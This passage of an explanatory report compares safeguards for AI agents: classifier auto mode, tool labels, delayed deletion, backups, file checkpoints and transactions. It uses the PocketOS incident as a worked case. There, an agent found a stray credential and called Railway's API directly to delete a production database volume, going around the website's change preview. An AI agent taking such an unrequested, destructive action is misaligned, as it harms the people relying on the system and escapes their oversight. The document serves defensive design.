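Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. The classifier adds a little time and computation to the calls it checks. According to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode is now the default on every plan. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production themselves. This is sensible because about one in nine clearly dangerous commands got past the classifier, but reviewers would have to be much more attentive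 than the testers were.

### Labels on tools

A harness could ask fewer questions if harmless tools were marked as such. The Model Context Protocol lets a tool's author attach four labels, which the protocol's maintainers describe in a March post (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The last column shows how the labels might apply to the shop's refund tool.

| Label | What it indicates | If missing, assume | Refund tool |
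|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | No | No |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may destroy something, not only add to it | Yes | Debatable |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments is safe | No | No |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside parties | Yes | Yes |

An application might run a tool labelled read-only without asking, show a warning before running one labelled destructive, and retry one labelled idempotent after a timeout. But a label can mislead even when the tool's author chose it honestly. A refund tool deletes nothing and adds a record, so its author could reasonably label it non-destructive, although the shop may never get the money back.

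A dishonest author can put a read-only label on a tool that deletes files. The protocol therefore calls the labels hints and tells applications not to trust them unless they come from a trusted server. During the original review, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked how an application could use a label it can't trust. The maintainers answer that anything that must be guaranteed should be enforced by a sandbox or a network control. A company that writes its own tools can rely on the labels much more.

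*What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) found no labels on 58.8% of the 2,766 tools it examined, and each server had labelled either all of its tools or none. Most applications also ignore the labels that exist. In 39 of the 41 products that Yao and colleagues examined, marking a tool as destructive did not change whether the user was asked for approval.

Yao and colleagues calculated what would happen if applications followed the cautious defaults and asked about every tool without a "read-only" or "non-destructive" label. They paired a sample of destructive tools with 25 applications. Nothing currently enforces a person's approval in 60.7% of the pairs, and the rule would reduce this to 5.4%. That figure would be higher if it included destructive tools that their search software missed. Users would also be asked about harmless tools more often, in 82.6% of pairs instead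 of 32.5%. Anthropic's testers quickly stopped noticing dangerous commands, so fatigue would probably undo some of the added protection.

### Previews, delayed deletion and backups

A preview, such as a dry run, gives a reviewer more information than the command does. Railway's website lists pending changes to a project, and the user can edit the list before applying it. In the PocketOS case, an entry such as "delete production database volume" would have been much easier to judge than a request containing the identifier `3d2c42fb`. But somebody still has to read the list, and the agent bypassed the website by calling Railway's API directly.

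Delayed deletion works even if nobody reads anything. The service stops showing the data but keeps it for a set period (48 hours at Railway). The customer's system may still go down, but one click brings the data back. The retained data takes up storage, and the delay is a nuisance when the user does want the data gone at once.

The delay covers only deletions made through the service that offers it. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a user on Railway's forum asked for the kind of recovery PocketOS had received. The user had deleted the data with a command inside the database. The reply said this was a very different case because Railway's safeguard applied to the deletion of a whole volume. From the outside, the volume still existed and only its contents had changed.

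Backups cover both cases if they are recent and a single mistake can't destroy them along with the original. Restoring a backup can also create new errors. When PocketOS first went back to its three-month-old copy, its newest customers were missing from the database, but Stripe still had them on record and kept billing them. An assistant working from the restored database would have found no record of those customers.

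### Undoing what an agent has done

Patil and colleagues argued in 2024 that people can judge the result of an action more easily than a proposed action. They suggested letting the agent act first, checking the outcome, and undoing it if necessary. If the service has no undo function, the software can sometimes create one, for example by saving a copy of an email before deleting it. If neither is possible, they recommended limiting the possible damage in advance, for example by letting an assistant read email but not send it.

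Undo works well for files. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that keeps an agent's changes separate from the user's real files until the user accepts them. It also takes *checkpoints*, saved copies of the files at different stages, and lets the agent inspect what each command changed. In 8 of 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed the damage and reversed it. In the other three, the agent thought the changes fit the task, but the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, YoloFS matched the ordinary set-up's 99% success rate with fewer questions to the user. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a harness that combines undo with automatic approval. The harness rolls back any command its approver blocks and tells the agent why.

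Restoring a checkpoint can't undo changes in another company's system. To reverse those, the harness needs a *compensating action*, a second call that offsets the first, such as cancelling a hotel booking. Some effects may remain, such as a cancellation fee.

A *transaction* groups several actions so that either all of them take effect or none do. Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, apply this idea to agents by sorting actions according to whether the software can delay or undo them. Suppose the shop's assistant has to mark Dana's order as refunded, save a note, refund her and send her an email:

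| Action | What happens at first | If the job fails before the end |
|---|---|---|
| Mark the order as refunded | The change takes effect | Atomix changes it back |
| Save a note to a local file | Atomix holds the change | Atomix discards it |
| Send the refund | Atomix holds the call | Dana receives no money |
| Send the email | Atomix holds the call | Dana receives no email |

Atomix releases the held actions only when the job is complete and no earlier job can still interfere. The rule for a transaction T is:

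frontier(r) ≥ e(T) for every r in R(T)

Atomix gives each job a place in a fixed sequence and tracks how far along that sequence all work has finished on each thing the job has read or may change. For example, if an earlier job is still changing the address on Dana's order, her refund waits. In 100 simulated runs where four agents worked on the same order, Atomix allowed no conflicting changes, compared with about five per run without transactions.

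The researchers also made 30% of tool calls fail in customer-service tasks from τ-bench. With Atomix, the agent completed 17 of 30 tasks without leaving duplicates or half-finished changes. With most other methods, it completed two or fewer. Restoring a checkpoint and rerunning the steps worked about as well as Atomix, with 16 tasks completed.

The two methods differed more when the job included an email. In 500 trials, the job failed or was cancelled, so the email should never have gone out:

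| Method | Emails sent by mistake |
|---|---|
| Atomix | 0 of 500 |
| Restoring a checkpoint and repeating | 200 of 500 |
| Compensating actions only | 400 of 500 |
| No protection | 500 of 500 |
| Atomix, with the email marked as reversible | 300 of 500 |

Two older transaction methods also sent none, but they needed 30 to 50 lines of code for each tool, compared with 17 for Atomix. The last row shows how much the results depend on the person who classifies the tools. Atomix also can't guarantee an all-or-nothing result when a job ends with two irreversible actions, because the first may succeed and the second fail. The prototype runs on a single machine, and every call has to pass through it.

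Transactions protect against interruptions more than against bad decisions. If the assistant refunds the wrong Dana and every step succeeds, Atomix will release the refund on schedule unless the developer has added a content check. Holding actions back can also cause confusion, because an agent told that its email is queued may tell the employee that it has been sent.

Some effects cannot be undone. An apology for a misdirected email doesn't change the fact that the recipient has read it. A company can replace a leaked password, but it cannot take back data that someone has already used the password to copy. Among the file incidents where Zhong and colleagues knew the outcome, 40% involved at least some permanent loss, and only 31% were easy to repair.

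### PocketOS with each safeguard added

The PocketOS agent used a stray token to delete the production volume with one request. Here is what each safeguard would probably have changed, taken on its own:

| Safeguard | Probable result |
|---|---|
| Token limited to web addresses | Railway rejects the request |
| Token limited to staging | Railway rejects the request, but the token may no longer do its original job |
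| Sandbox around the project's files | The agent never finds the token, if the file is outside the sandbox |
| Network restrictions | No change if the staging task also needs access to Railway |
| Permission prompt | A careful reader might stop it, but the volume's identifier doesn't show that it is live |
| Having to type the volume's name | The user probably notices, if the agent can't fill in the name itself |
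| A classifier like auto mode | Probably blocks the request, because nobody asked for a deletion |
| Tool labels | No change, because the agent wrote its own web request |
| Delayed deletion | The service goes down, and PocketOS restores the volume within 48 hours |
| Recent, separate backup | PocketOS loses only what has changed since the backup |
| Transaction | No change, because the agent's request bypasses the software, and no step fails anyway |

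The limited token is the strongest of these safeguards because it doesn't depend on anyone's judgement at the time. Delayed deletion is nearly as good, and it also protects a user who deletes the wrong volume by hand. Neither would have slowed the agent's ordinary work much, whereas a prompt before every command would have slowed it considerably and might still have failed.

### Which safeguard helps with which failure

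The next table extends the comparison to the other kinds of failure. "Helps" means that a test, or the way the safeguard works, gives good reason to expect less damage. "Untested" means that the effect is plausible but has not been measured directly. For repeated actions, an idempotency key is still the most direct remedy.

| Safeguard | Injected instruction | Wrong target or scope | Live system taken for a simulation | Wrong about what has happened | Main cost |
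|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow credentials | Helps | Helps between systems, not within one | Helps | Doesn't help | Work stops when a permission is missing |
| Isolation | Helps | Helps outside the sandbox | Helps if the set-up is correct | Doesn't help | Blocks some legitimate work |
| Permission prompts | Helps a little | Helps a little | Untested | Untested | Frequent interruptions |
| Auto mode | Helps | Helps | Untested | Untested | Slight delay, some false alarms |
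| Tool labels | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | More prompts if applications follow the defaults |
| File checkpoints and staged changes | Untested | Helps with files | Untested | Helps with files | Users have to review the changes |
| Delayed deletion and backups | Helps with deletions, not leaks | Helps with deletions | Helps with deletions | Doesn't help with duplicates | Storage, and deleted data remains for a time |
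| Transactions | Doesn't help if the job completes | Doesn't help if the job completes | Doesn't help if the job completes | Helps | Code for every tool, and delayed actions |
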